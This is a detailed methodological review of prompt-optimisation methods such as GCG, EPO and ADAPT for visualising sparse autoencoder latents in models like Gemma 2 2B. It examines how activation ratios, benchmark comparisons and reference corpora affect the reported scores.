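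Cardoso and colleagues measure the prompt's activation at its last token, while a top dataset example is usually a passage whose activation peaks somewhere in the middle. The comparison is less unfair than it looks because, in a left-to-right language model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Cutting the toy sentence after "magnet" would make "magnet" the last token and leave its activation at 3.5. A last-token score can understate a finished prompt's peak activation, but an optimiser that targets the last token can still find prompts that peak there.

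Means are harder to compare because they depend on length. If a latent has an activation of 5 on "magnet" and zero elsewhere, a ten-token prompt with one "magnet" has a mean of 0.5, and a 128-token passage with one "magnet" has a mean of about 0.04. The ratio of the prompt's mean to the passage's would be 12.8, even though "magnet" activates the latent equally strongly in both texts.

The choice between peak and mean activation can also change which method ranks higher. In *ContextBench*, GCG beats EPO on about 6% of latents by peak activation and on 68% by mean activation. *ContextBench* changed the optimisation target along with the score, so the two comparisons use different prompts. It favours the peak, partly because Neuronpedia selects its examples by peak activation.

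Lim and colleagues choose the top images for a latent by counting the patches on which it is active, so an image with faint activations on 100 patches ranks above one with very strong activations on five. A generated image that maximises the activation on one patch could look like a failure next to these examples, and a ratio between its activation and their patch counts would be meaningless.

Length also affects peak activation, because a longer passage has more tokens that could activate the latent strongly and more context before them. A latent that responds to a long discussion of magnets may need more than ten tokens of context. Rerunning the top dataset examples with only the ten tokens ending at the peak would show how much of the reference maximum depends on earlier text. If the maximum drops from 40 to 30, a ten-token prompt that reaches 33 scores higher than the shortened examples,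 though its ratio to the original maximum is only 0.83.

### The start of the text

Many language models place a special start token before every text. Nothing comes before it, so in a left-to-right model its activation vector is the same for every prompt. If a latent is strongly active on the start token and the researcher takes the peak over all positions, every prompt may get the same score.

The activation vector at the first position can also be very different from those at other positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector at certain tokens. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance of the activation vectors, but only 3% when the first position is excluded. The SAE latents that reconstruct this direction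 activate almost only on the start token.

But leaving out the first position doesn't solve the problem in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after Delisle and Tan left out that position. A researcher working with a new model would also have to look for such tokens elsewhere in the text.

Lieberum and colleagues left start, end and padding tokens out of the training data for Gemma Scope, so the SAEs never learned to reconstruct those vectors and their activations there mean little. A ratio comparing the generated input with the dataset should exclude these tokens from both. The input should still include the start token if the reference activations were recorded with it, because it can change the activations of later tokens.

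### Before or after the bias and threshold

An encoder computes a latent's activation in stages, and a researcher can read off a value at any of them. Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU with a learned threshold θ for each latent. Values above θ pass through unchanged and all others become zero. For a latent with a bias of −2 and a threshold of 3, the stages might look like this:

| Input | Product of encoder weights and vector | After adding the bias | After the threshold |
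|---|---|---|---|
| Top dataset example | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt A | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt B | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Prompt A has a ratio of 0.58 at the first stage and 0.50 at the other two. Prompt B's ratios at the three stages are 0.38, 0.25 and 0. If a researcher divides prompt A's first value by a published maximum from the last stage, the result is 0.70, which isn't the correct ratio for any stage. The threshold's effect also varies across a model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the learned thresholds for Gemma 2 2B, and they seem to be higher in later layers.

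Shabalin and colleagues warn that their dot-product scores are not comparable with Neuronpedia's values. The scores leave out the bias and use the decoder's direction, which may not match the encoder's weights.

A simple check can catch most of these mismatches. The researcher runs the top dataset examples through the same code as the generated prompts and divides their activations by the published reference maximum. The highest ratio should be 1. *ContextBench* includes such examples as a baseline. Their average peak score is 0.85, but one reaches 35.4. Some scores are negative, which is impossible for an activation after a ReLU or a positive threshold.

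The most likely explanation is that the benchmark and Neuronpedia measured activations differently for some latents, perhaps at different stages of the encoder or with different text before the peak. If so, the benchmark's average ratios are unreliable. Its pairwise win rates are more reliable because the benchmark ran both prompts through the same code, and the faulty denominator cancels out when they are compared.

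## What did a direct comparison of four methods find, and was it fair?

Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG, BEAST, EPO and their own method, ADAPT, on the same 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, and ADAPT performed much better than the other three. Its lead over GCG is probably real. The results are much weaker evidence that ADAPT is better than EPO, because EPO had a different aim and a small budget. *ContextBench* also ranks EPO and GCG in the opposite order.

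### The results

The latents belong to Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. These SAEs read the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Cardoso and colleagues chose six of the model's 26 layers (3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25) and took 81 latents from each, spread over 27 types. They report four latents per type, but that would make 108 per layer and 648 in all. Three per type would make 81 per layer and 486 in all, so "four" is probably a misprint.

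The score was the raw activation, however garbled the prompt. ADAPT beat each of the other three methods on most latents:

| Pair | Latents won by the first method | Latents won by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% | 12.8% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% | 49.8% |

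ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the 486 latents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 74%, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. GCG's lead over BEAST is less certain, with an interval of 52% to 61%, and BEAST and EPO are level. ADAPT's and BEAST's win rates against each other add up to only 96.8%, while those for every other pair add up to 100%. The missing 3.2% may be ties, since both methods use beam search and could return the same prompt, or one of the figures may be wrong.

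Cardoso and colleagues also report a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for ADAPT against GCG, but not for the other pairs. The result is p < 10⁻²⁸. A p-value isn't a measure of how large an advantage is, because it also shrinks as the number of latents grows. In this case, though, we can work backwards to an effect size. The test ranks the 486 latents by the size of the difference between the methods, and these ranks add up to 118,341. If the methods were equally good, the latents on which ADAPT wins would hold about half of that total, with a standard deviation of about 3,100. A p-value of 10⁻²⁸ lies about 11 standard deviations away, which gives ADAPT's wins a share of

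(59,170 + 11.1 × 3,100) / 118,341 ≈ 0.79

ADAPT therefore wins on 70% of the latents, but those wins make up at least 79% of the rank total, so its wins tend to be larger than its losses. The paper doesn't specify whether the test used raw activations or ratios. If it used raw activations, the later layers probably account for much of this difference in size, because their activations are larger.

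The paper also plots the mean activation ratio for each layer. ADAPT does best or ties for best in all six layers. Among the older methods, GCG does best in the early layers, and BEAST is slightly ahead in the last ones.

The rank matrices show how often two methods succeed on the same latents by cross-tabulating the activation ranks their prompts achieved, with rank 5 as the cut-off for success. ADAPT succeeded on many latents where GCG failed, and the reverse was true for few. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents, and many of the latents where only GCG succeeded were in early layers.

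This suggests comparing ADAPT with running both GCG and BEAST and keeping the better prompt, which the paper doesn't test. The win rates put bounds on the result. ADAPT fails to beat GCG on 29.6% of latents and BEAST on 16.0%, so it beats both on at least 54.4% (if those are all different latents) and at most 70.4% (if they overlap as much as possible). ADAPT would therefore win on more than half the latents, even though the alternative takes two runs.

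### Similar running times, different searches

Cardoso and colleagues give a single running time for all four methods, about 80 seconds, so we can't check that each had the same amount of time. Their settings do allow a rough estimate of what each method did in a run:

| | GCG | BEAST | EPO | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 50 | 10 | 50 | beam search, then 25 |
| Prompts kept at each iteration | 6 | 128 | 6 | 10 or 20 |
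| Candidate prompts tested | 9,600 | 41,000 | 9,600 | 26,000 to 43,000 |
| Prompts for which it computed a gradient | 300 | 0 | 150 | 125 |

GCG tests 32 candidates for each of six prompts in each of 50 iterations, or 9,600 in total. ADAPT tests 5,000 single tokens at the start, between 9,000 and 26,000 candidates in the beam search, and about 12,000 in its main loop. The beam search estimate assumes nine steps to grow from one token to ten, and its range depends on whether ADAPT's three groups share one beam of 30 prompts or each have their own.

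ADAPT thus tries about three to four times as many candidates as GCG. This may still be fair, because ADAPT computes fewer gradients and many of its early candidates are only a few tokens long. BEAST tests four times as many candidates as GCG and still loses to it more often than not, so testing more candidates doesn't ensure a better result. Running time is a better basis for comparison, but it has to be measured for each method because it is hard to estimate from the settings. Even the developers of these methods disagree about what takes the most time. Thompson and colleagues say that EPO is slow because it must run the model on every candidate, whereas *ContextBench* says that computing the gradients takes up most of the time.

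The starting points may matter more. GCG starts from the same six prompts for every latent, while ADAPT first tries 5,000 single tokens on the latent being tested, which amounts to a small dataset search. For a latent that fires on only a few tokens, this search could solve most of the problem before the main loop begins.

One could test how much of ADAPT's advantage comes from its starting prompts by giving the best prompts from its beam search to GCG and letting GCG run for the remaining time. If GCG then did as well as ADAPT, the advantage would come mainly from the starting prompts, and the separate groups and mixed types of swap would add little. Cardoso and colleagues don't report this test, or any version of ADAPT with one part removed. Their results support the claim that ADAPT as a whole works better than GCG, but don't show which parts are responsible.

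Another problem is that Cardoso and colleagues were testing their own method, ADAPT, which they had designed around failures they saw in GCG on this task. For the other methods, they used what they call sensible defaults, taken from the original implementations, but defaults can suit a short run poorly. For example, GCG and EPO both drew replacements from a shortlist of 512 tokens. Thompson and colleagues chose that number for EPO to encourage variety, and report that shorter lists converge faster but give much less fluent prompts. In their adversarial work, they used 32. The benchmark ran for only 50 iterations and did not reward fluency, so a shorter list might have improved both methods.

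EPO's run was also far shorter than its designers intended. Thompson and colleagues used 300 iterations with eight prompts and 32 candidates for each, or 76,800 candidates in total, eight times as many as in the benchmark. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin and colleagues tested 768,000 candidates per latent in about five minutes. But the shorter run may have hurt EPO's results less than it seems, because Thompson and colleagues found that much of the progress in later iterations was at the fluent end of the frontier, which the benchmark does not take into account.

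### Scoring a fluent method on raw activation

EPO produced six prompts using fluency penalties with weights from 0.1 to 15. At a weight of 15, lowering the average cross-entropy by 1 improves the objective as much as raising the activation by 15. Optimising with that weight will often produce a more fluent prompt with a lower activation, which is treated as a failure in a benchmark that scores only activation.

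Cardoso and colleagues added the fluency penalty to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 and reran the search on 50 latents. Higher weights led to lower activations across the set. This is evidence against the idea that a fluency penalty helps a search avoid dead ends, at least when the weight stays constant. ADAPT's penalty rises gradually, so it has little effect on the early search.

EPO's prompts are also less independent than GCG's. GCG runs six separate searches, and the benchmark takes the best result. If one search has a 30% chance of finding a strong prompt, the chance that at least one of six independent searches does so is

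1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

EPO's six prompts tend to become variations on a single text, so they protect against a bad start much less than six separate attempts would. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge this, likening EPO to a single GCG search that puts extra effort into fluent variations. GCG's 63.2% win rate over EPO therefore partly reflects that GCG had six attempts and EPO had something closer to one.

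A fairer test of EPO would set a fluency limit and compare the highest activations among the prompts that meet it. It would also include EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, stronger variants of EPO that Cardoso and colleagues describe but don't test. They exclude methods that call a large language model because they consider them too expensive for this task. That seems inconsistent with *ContextBench*, where such calls add little to the running time.

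### How much is luck?

Chance affects GCG's results, as the typical gap of a fifth of the reference maximum between runs from the same prompt showed. Cardoso and colleagues measured this gap on 50 latents from the last three layers, weighted towards those that GCG finds hard. They define a latent's hardness as its reference maximum divided by GCG's average activation over all six prompts and all iterations. A latent with a reference maximum of 40 on which GCG averages 10 has a hardness of 4. (The printed formula mistakenly uses the negative of the activation and then replaces negative values with zero. Taken literally, it would make every latent that GCG activates throughout infinitely hard.)

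The exact figure, 0.20, is the median gap between the best and worst of three runs. If the results followed a normal distribution, this would imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 for one run and 0.18 for the difference between two runs. When one method reaches a ratio of 0.85 on a latent and another reaches 0.75, the difference may be due to chance alone.

Luck can't explain ADAPT's overall lead, because it would favour each of two equally good methods about half the time, but it does make the win rate harder to interpret. If method A were better than method B by 0.10 on every latent, it would win every time without luck, but only about 71% of the time if luck gave the difference a standard deviation of 0.18. A method could also win 71% of the time by being much better on 71% of latents and worse on the rest. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it reports only one result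 per method and latent.

The effect of the starting prompt is less certain than Cardoso and colleagues suggest. They compared the best and worst of their six starting prompts, ranked by average results in the main benchmark. The best, a text generated by a language model, beat the worst, a string of random tokens, in 62% of configurations. If each of the 50 latents counts once, that is 31 wins, with a confidence interval of about 48% to 74%, which is compatible with no difference. They call the advantage consistent in one place and, more accurately, say in another that it doesn't fully predict the outcome. The comparison also used only one prompt of each kind, so it can't show that generated text is generally a better start than random tokens.

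The same selection of latents is a problem for later comparisons. If researchers choose latents because GCG did badly on them, other methods can beat GCG more easily on that set than on a random one. Most of the latents in the paper's human ratings come from this set.

### What a stronger comparison would need

The most useful addition would be repeated runs with different random seeds. Five runs per latent would show how much each method's results vary, and whether ADAPT has a small advantage on every latent or a large one on some. At 80 seconds per run, the original benchmark of four methods and 486 latents takes about 43 GPU-hours. Five runs would take 216 hours, or nine days on one GPU, which most research groups could manage.

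Each method should also have the same number of independent attempts, or the same total time to divide into any number of attempts. Otherwise, the best of six results from one method is compared with a single result from another. Where the methods allow it, they should start from the same prompts.

The statistical test should be paired, comparing the methods on each latent before averaging. Suppose method A has ratios of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 on three latents, and method B has 0.3, 1.0 and 1.6. The averages are 0.87 and 0.97, a small difference compared with the spread between latents, so a test that treats the two sets of ratios as unrelated would find almost nothing. But B's ratio is 0.1 higher than A's on every latent. Cardoso and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which is suitable because it is paired. Reporting the median difference in ratio as well would show how much better ADAPT's prompts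 are. If there are several runs per latent, the researcher should average them before the test, because five runs on one latent provide less information than one run on each of five latents.

Finally, the results should be grouped by layer, because GCG beats BEAST on 56.4% of all latents but BEAST is slightly ahead in the last layers. If GCG won 70% of the time in three layers and 43% in the other three, the overall rate would be about the same but would describe neither half of the model. With 81 latents per layer, a 70% win rate in one layer has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the results can show large differences between layers but not small ones.

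Cardoso and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of latents from each type, so rare types count as much as common ones. Their 70.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often ADAPT would beat GCG on a latent drawn at random from the SAE.

### *ContextBench* reverses the order of EPO and GCG

*ContextBench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, collects 205 latents, 102 from Gemma Scope and 103 from a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Its published results cover only the 102 Gemma latents, all from layer 15 or later. For each latent, the team started the methods from three random pieces of web text and ran them for 150 iterations on 36-token prompts. They then compared the prompts that activated the latent most strongly among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

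| | Win rate against EPO | Win rate against GCG | Win rate against the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 92.4% | about 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 6.3% | – | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 17.9% | 17.3% |

The GPT-4o row shows results for prompts that GPT-4o wrote after reading a description of the latent and its top dataset examples. These prompts were fluent but usually activated the latent less than the best dataset example did.

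EPO and GCG are the only methods that both benchmarks tested, and the results conflict. GCG beats EPO on 63% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' benchmark but on only 6% in *ContextBench*.

The fluency limit can't be the main reason EPO beats GCG, although GCG's prompts often fall outside it. The 92.4% win rate already leaves out latents for which GCG had no acceptable prompt, and it matches 73 wins on 79 latents. EPO also stays ahead when *ContextBench* drops the limit, with a mean peak ratio of 3.33 against 2.18 for GCG. Those ratios have the unreliable denominators described earlier, but we wouldn't expect a gap this large in EPO's favour if GCG's only disadvantage were its garbled prompts.

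A more likely cause is EPO's larger budget. *ContextBench* treats GCG as EPO with a population of one, so EPO works on eight prompts while GCG works on one. If both make the same number of candidates from each prompt, EPO tests eight times as many. EPO also had more acceptable prompts to choose from, about 7.5 per latent compared with 1.6 for GCG. When Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts and the same number of candidates, GCG did better.

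The choice of layers may add to the gap. GCG was strongest in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, and *ContextBench* includes no latents from those layers. Its prompts are also more than three times as long, so GCG has more tokens to improve one at a time. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

The ranking within *ContextBench* also depends on the objective. When the target is mean activation, GCG also beats EPO-Inpainting on 59.8% of latents and the dataset examples on 75.2%. The paper calls EPO-Inpainting the best method. By peak activation, it beats EPO-Assist on 56% of latents, but the confidence interval is 46% to 66%, so the two may be equally good. By mean activation, EPO-Assist beats EPO-Inpainting on 64% of latents.

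*ContextBench* uses two significance tests to compare the methods, running each separately for latents of low, medium and high density, diversity and locality. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the methods' average scores differ by more than the scatter within each method would explain. The Kruskal–Wallis test compares ranks instead, so a few extreme scores affect it less. Both tests gave significant results in eight of the nine groups. In the ninth, latents that respond to a small range of tokens, the ANOVA gave p = 0.30 and the Kruskal–Wallis test gave p of about 10⁻¹⁸. One reason for the difference may be the dataset example with a score of 35.4, which belongs to this group and would increase the scatter.

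These tests provide little evidence about which search method is best. They only test whether all the methods are the same, and GPT-4o and the dataset examples perform so much worse that the tests would find a difference even if EPO, EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting were identical. They also don't account for every method having run on the same latents. The paired win rates and their confidence intervals are more informative.

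A fluency limit can also reverse the result of a comparison with dataset examples. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a search over 100 million tokens for 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. Without a limit, EPO's prompts aligned better with the directions than anything in the corpus. When the prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus examples aligned slightly better. In *ContextBench*, which uses a looser limit of 9 and targets SAE latents, EPO still beats the dataset examples about 95% of the time.

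No one appears to have repeated either benchmark on a newer model, or compared ADAPT with EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting. Cardoso and colleagues list larger models and other kinds of latent as future work. The 103 Llama latents already selected for *ContextBench* would be a convenient place to start, since their SAEs come from a different model family and have 131,000 latents each.

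## How far does the score depend on the reference dataset?

The reference maximum, the activation ratio and the activation rank all depend on the corpus as well as the latent. A prompt that activates the latent more strongly than every example in a small corpus may rank below dozens of examples in a larger one. The type of text also matters, since the same prompt may rank above every example in a collection of novels but below every example in a collection of court rulings.

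### How the maximum grows with the corpus

Suppose that a latent is active on m tokens of a corpus and that its activations follow an exponential distribution with scale b. The share of activations above any value x is then

e^(−x/b)

so about 37% of them exceed b, 14% exceed 2b and 5% exceed 3b.

To find the expected maximum, imagine the m activations in order from lowest to highest. The lowest averages b/m. Above any cut-off, an exponential distribution has the same shape as it has above zero, so the other m − 1 activations behave like a fresh sample that starts from the lowest one. The second lowest is therefore b/(m − 1) higher on average, the next is b/(m − 2) higher again, and so on up to the gap between the two highest activations, which averages b. Adding these steps gives

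E[maximum] = b(1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ b(ln m + 0.58)

Doubling the corpus adds about 0.7b to the expected maximum, however large the corpus already was. Ten times as much text adds 2.3b.

As an illustration, with invented latents, take a corpus of 3 million tokens. A common latent is active on 1% of them and a rare latent on 0.001%. Both have the same b, and a search has found an input that reaches 12b for each:

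| | Common latent | Rare latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens in the corpus | 30,000 | 30 |
| Expected reference maximum | 10.9b | 4.0b |
| Activation ratio of the generated input | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Range of ratios across 90% of such corpora | 0.90 to 1.30 | 1.9 to 5.1 |
| Ratio with ten times as much text | 0.91 | 1.9 |

The two inputs are equally strong relative to their latents' usual activations. The rare latent's ratio is nearly three times as high only because the corpus contains so few of its activations. Another 3 million tokens from the same source could easily, by chance, give the common latent a ratio below 1, and could halve or double the rare latent's ratio.

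The rank changes in the same way. An input that reaches 5b would probably have rank 1 for the rare latent, because it exceeds the expected maximum of 4.0b. For the common latent, the 15th-highest activation is about 7.6b, so the same input would have rank 16.

The formula treats activations as independent, but neighbouring tokens often activate a latent for the same reason. If the common latent's activations came in runs of ten nearly identical values, its 30,000 active tokens would count as only about 3,000 independent ones, and the expected maximum would drop to 8.6b.

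Most latents are closer to the common one than to the rare one. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three types of SAE, each with 32 latents active per token, and gives median densities of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10%. In 3 million tokens, the expected maximum would rise only from 9.5b at the lowest of these densities to 11.0b at the highest. But densities vary widely within one SAE. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the density has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so some latents are many times rarer than the median. They also found that typical densities fall as an SAE gets more latents. On a fixed corpus, larger SAEs will therefore tend to have lower reference maxima relative to b, which are easier for a visualisation to exceed.

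### Do latents have exponential tails?

An exponential tail appears as a straight line on a histogram with a logarithmic scale for the counts. Researchers have informally noticed such tails in many neurons, but no one seems to have published a fit for SAE latents. The little evidence available suggests that no single shape fits all latents.

A thinner tail would make the corpus matter less. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, draws activation strengths from a normal distribution and replaces negative values with zero. This distribution is a modelling choice, not a measurement. Under it, if a latent's average activation is twice its standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is about 4.0σ for 30 activations and 6.1σ for 30,000. The common latent's maximum is then 1.5 times the rare latent's, compared with 2.7 times under the exponential assumption, so the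 rare latent's ratio is still inflated, but much less.

Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that a latent's activations often have several modes (separate humps in the histogram), especially in early layers. The maximum can then jump as the corpus grows instead of rising steadily. Suppose one activation in 1,000 belongs to a separate hump around 20b and the others follow the exponential. A corpus with 300 activations has only a 26% chance of including one from the hump, so its maximum will usually be about 6b. A corpus with 30,000 activations will contain about 30 from the hump, and its maximum will be at least 20b.

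For some latents, more text would hardly change the maximum. Gao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 Small that responds to the first position of a text, where its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. It also has many much weaker activations at later positions. A few texts are enough to find a maximum near 14.8. An exponential curve fitted to the weaker activations would wrongly predict that the maximum keeps rising as more text is added.

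The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect reasonably well, but not its size for a particular latent. A researcher can check the size directly by computing the latent's maximum activation on a tenth of the corpus, then a third, then all of it, and seeing whether the maximum has levelled off.

### The corpora behind published scores

Shabalin and colleagues reported that EPO found prompts for GPT-2 that beat every example in a dataset of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. For one latent, which responds to text about legalisation and decriminalisation, their first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than any passage in the dataset. This shows that EPO can work on SAE latents, but if a latent rarely activates, beating its maximum over 3 million tokens may not be difficult.

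Cardoso and colleagues took their reference values for Gemma 2 2B from Neuronpedia, which uses a slightly larger corpus. For the 16,384-latent SAE at layer 12, Neuronpedia lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. The passages come from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, with its copyrighted parts removed. Neuronpedia lists the same corpus for layer 0, so it probably used one corpus for all six layers in the benchmark.

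Neuronpedia's corpora for other models differ in size, source or both. For an SAE in Gemma 2 27B, Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages from the Pile, a third fewer than for Gemma 2 2B. For older SAEs in the original Gemma 2B, it used the same number of passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A ratio of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in each of these models.

The size of the SAE adds to the difference. The average density of its latents is the average number active per token divided by the total number of latents. For the layer 12 SAE in Gemma 2 2B, this is 82/16,384, or 0.50%, so an average latent has about 24,000 activations in Neuronpedia's corpus. For an SAE with 131,072 latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia lists an average of 121 active latents per token and a corpus of 24,576 passages, so an average latent has a density of 0.092% and about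 2,900 activations. If both of these average latents had exponential tails, an input that reached 12b would have a ratio of 1.13 for the smaller SAE and 1.40 for the larger one.

All these corpora are tiny compared with the SAEs' training data. Each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, at least 800 times as many as Neuronpedia searched for the 2B model. A latent with a density of 0.50% has 20 million activations in 4 billion tokens. If the exponential tail continues that far, their expected maximum is 17.4b, and the input at 12b would have a ratio of 0.69 instead of 1.13. Cardoso and colleagues mention, as an argument for generating inputs, that searched datasets are small and may contain few good examples of a latent. That is a fair argument for the method, but the same shortage makes it easier for a generated input to get a high score.

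Passage length matters as well. Neuronpedia's passages have 128 tokens, but its settings for the layer 12 SAE list a context size of 1,024 tokens. A latent that responds to something far back in the text may never reach its maximum activation in the shorter passages. Gao and colleagues found one latent in GPT-2 Small that activates more strongly as the text goes on, so longer passages might well give it a higher maximum. Their passages had 64 tokens, which they thought might be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

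### When another corpus suggests another meaning

The choice of corpus can change what a unit seems to respond to as well as how high its maximum activation is. The best-known evidence comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: one of Quora questions, two of Wikipedia text, and one of sentences from online novels. They represented each sentence by the final layer's vector at the special token BERT places at the start. They treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron and looked for the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most.

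Neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles only on the Quora questions. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling objects from briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Top examples for random directions showed patterns in 82% of sets, about the same as for neurons. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

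Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together within each region, so the top ten tend to resemble each other even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

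Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The team divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Depending on the dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce if the datasets were independent.

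Another result from the study directly affects activation ratios. The team compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of datasets, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten values from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other. A generated input with an activation between the two ranges would have rank 1 against one dataset and rank 11 or worse against the other.

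A few unusual sentences also had a large influence. One Quora question about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. Leaving out the most distant 1%, or 10%, did not remove the illusion, so outliers can't be the main cause. But a single outlier could still determine the reference maximum for many units.

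### Do SAE latents have the same problem?

The BERT study predates the use of SAEs on large language models and looked at neurons instead of latents. A BERT neuron has some activation value on every sentence, so every dataset yields ten top sentences, even if it contains nothing relevant. An SAE latent, by contrast, is zero on most inputs. If a dataset lacks what the latent responds to, the latent's activations should be zero or weak, so the researcher would know not to trust the examples.

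This is roughly what Lim and colleagues found with images. They trained their SAE on ImageNet and collected top images for the same latents from four other datasets, of flowers, pets, food and general objects. A latent for hockey and skating had low activations on flowers and pets, and its top images there were hard to interpret. Its activations were higher on the food dataset, where the top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a video-game character on roller skates. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a handful of latents that the team chose to show. The hockey latent also shows why a ratio can be meaningless. A generated picture of a hockey match would have a very high ratio against photographs of pets, but that ratio would not measure the picture's quality.

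A less reassuring case comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested whether single latents could classify text and then had GPT-4o describe the best ones. One latent's activation would be higher on a random example about Italy than on a random other example about 99% of the time, but GPT-4o described it as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent may respond to Italian names and other Italian things, with researchers' names at the top of the examples that GPT-4o saw, or the description may just be poor. Either way, nobody would have predicted the latent's behaviour on the Italian examples from that description.

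Gao and colleagues also say that many random activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, do not yet fit a single meaning. SAE latents may suffer from the illusion less often than BERT neurons, but nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on SAE latents, with several corpora, random directions as a control and annotators who don't know the condition.

### Making the reference fairer

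Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. For a generated input, that means reporting a ratio for each corpus, along with the number of tokens on which the latent was active. Pooling the corpora and using the highest maximum gives a stricter test but hides differences between them. For example, an input with a ratio of 0.8 against scientific papers and 4.0 against novels would have a pooled ratio of just 0.8. Adding corpora doesn't guarantee that any of them contains the right text, and four collections of edited English may share the same gaps.

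A researcher can make latents comparable by using the same number of active tokens for each. With 1,000 activations each, the common and rare latents from the illustration would both have an expected maximum of 7.5b, and an input at 12b would have a ratio of 1.6 for both. Averaging the maximum over many random samples of 1,000 would also reduce the effect of luck, at least for latents with far more than 1,000 activations. Rare latents are the difficulty, because collecting 1,000 activations takes 100 million tokens of text for the rare latent, compared with 100,000 for the common one. In Neuronpedia's 4.7 million tokens, any latent with a density below 0.021% would have fewer than 1,000 activations. The choice of 1,000 is also arbitrary, and a higher number would lower every ratio. Because active tokens cluster, counting separate passages would be better than counting tokens.

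A fitted tail uses more of the data than the maximum does. The researcher picks a fairly high cut-off u and estimates b as the average amount by which the activations above u exceed it. If d is the share of all tokens with activations above u, then the amount of text expected to contain one activation as high as a is

e^((a − u)/b) / d

tokens. In the illustration, where u is zero, an input at 12b corresponds to 16 million tokens for the common latent and 16 billion for the rare one. This is easier to interpret than ratios of 1.10 and 3.0, because it indicates how long a dataset search would need to be to find an equally strong example.

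But small errors in b have a large effect. With only 30 activations, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 18%. An estimate 18% too high turns e¹² from 163,000 into about 26,000, and one 18% too low turns it into 2.4 million. The method also fails for latents with several modes or a hard upper limit. Trying it would take little new computation, since much of the data already exists. A dataset on Hugging Face uses Neuronpedia's field names and includes each latent's density, approximate maximum and histogram, though the histograms may be too coarse to show the shape of the extreme tail.

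Removing duplicates doesn't change the reference maximum, but it corrects the number of activations, because 50 copies of a notice provide no more information than one. It doesn't deal with strange passages that occur only once. Filters can also remove too much. Gao and colleagues describe a latent in GPT-2 Small that responds to repetition, with top examples such as series of dates and records of chess games. A filter that removes repetitive passages as well as duplicates would delete the text that activates this latent most. To keep a few odd passages from dominating, researchers can sample examples from several levels of activation, a strategy that *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes for writing explanations. This gives a better picture of the latent but doesn't produce a new reference maximum.

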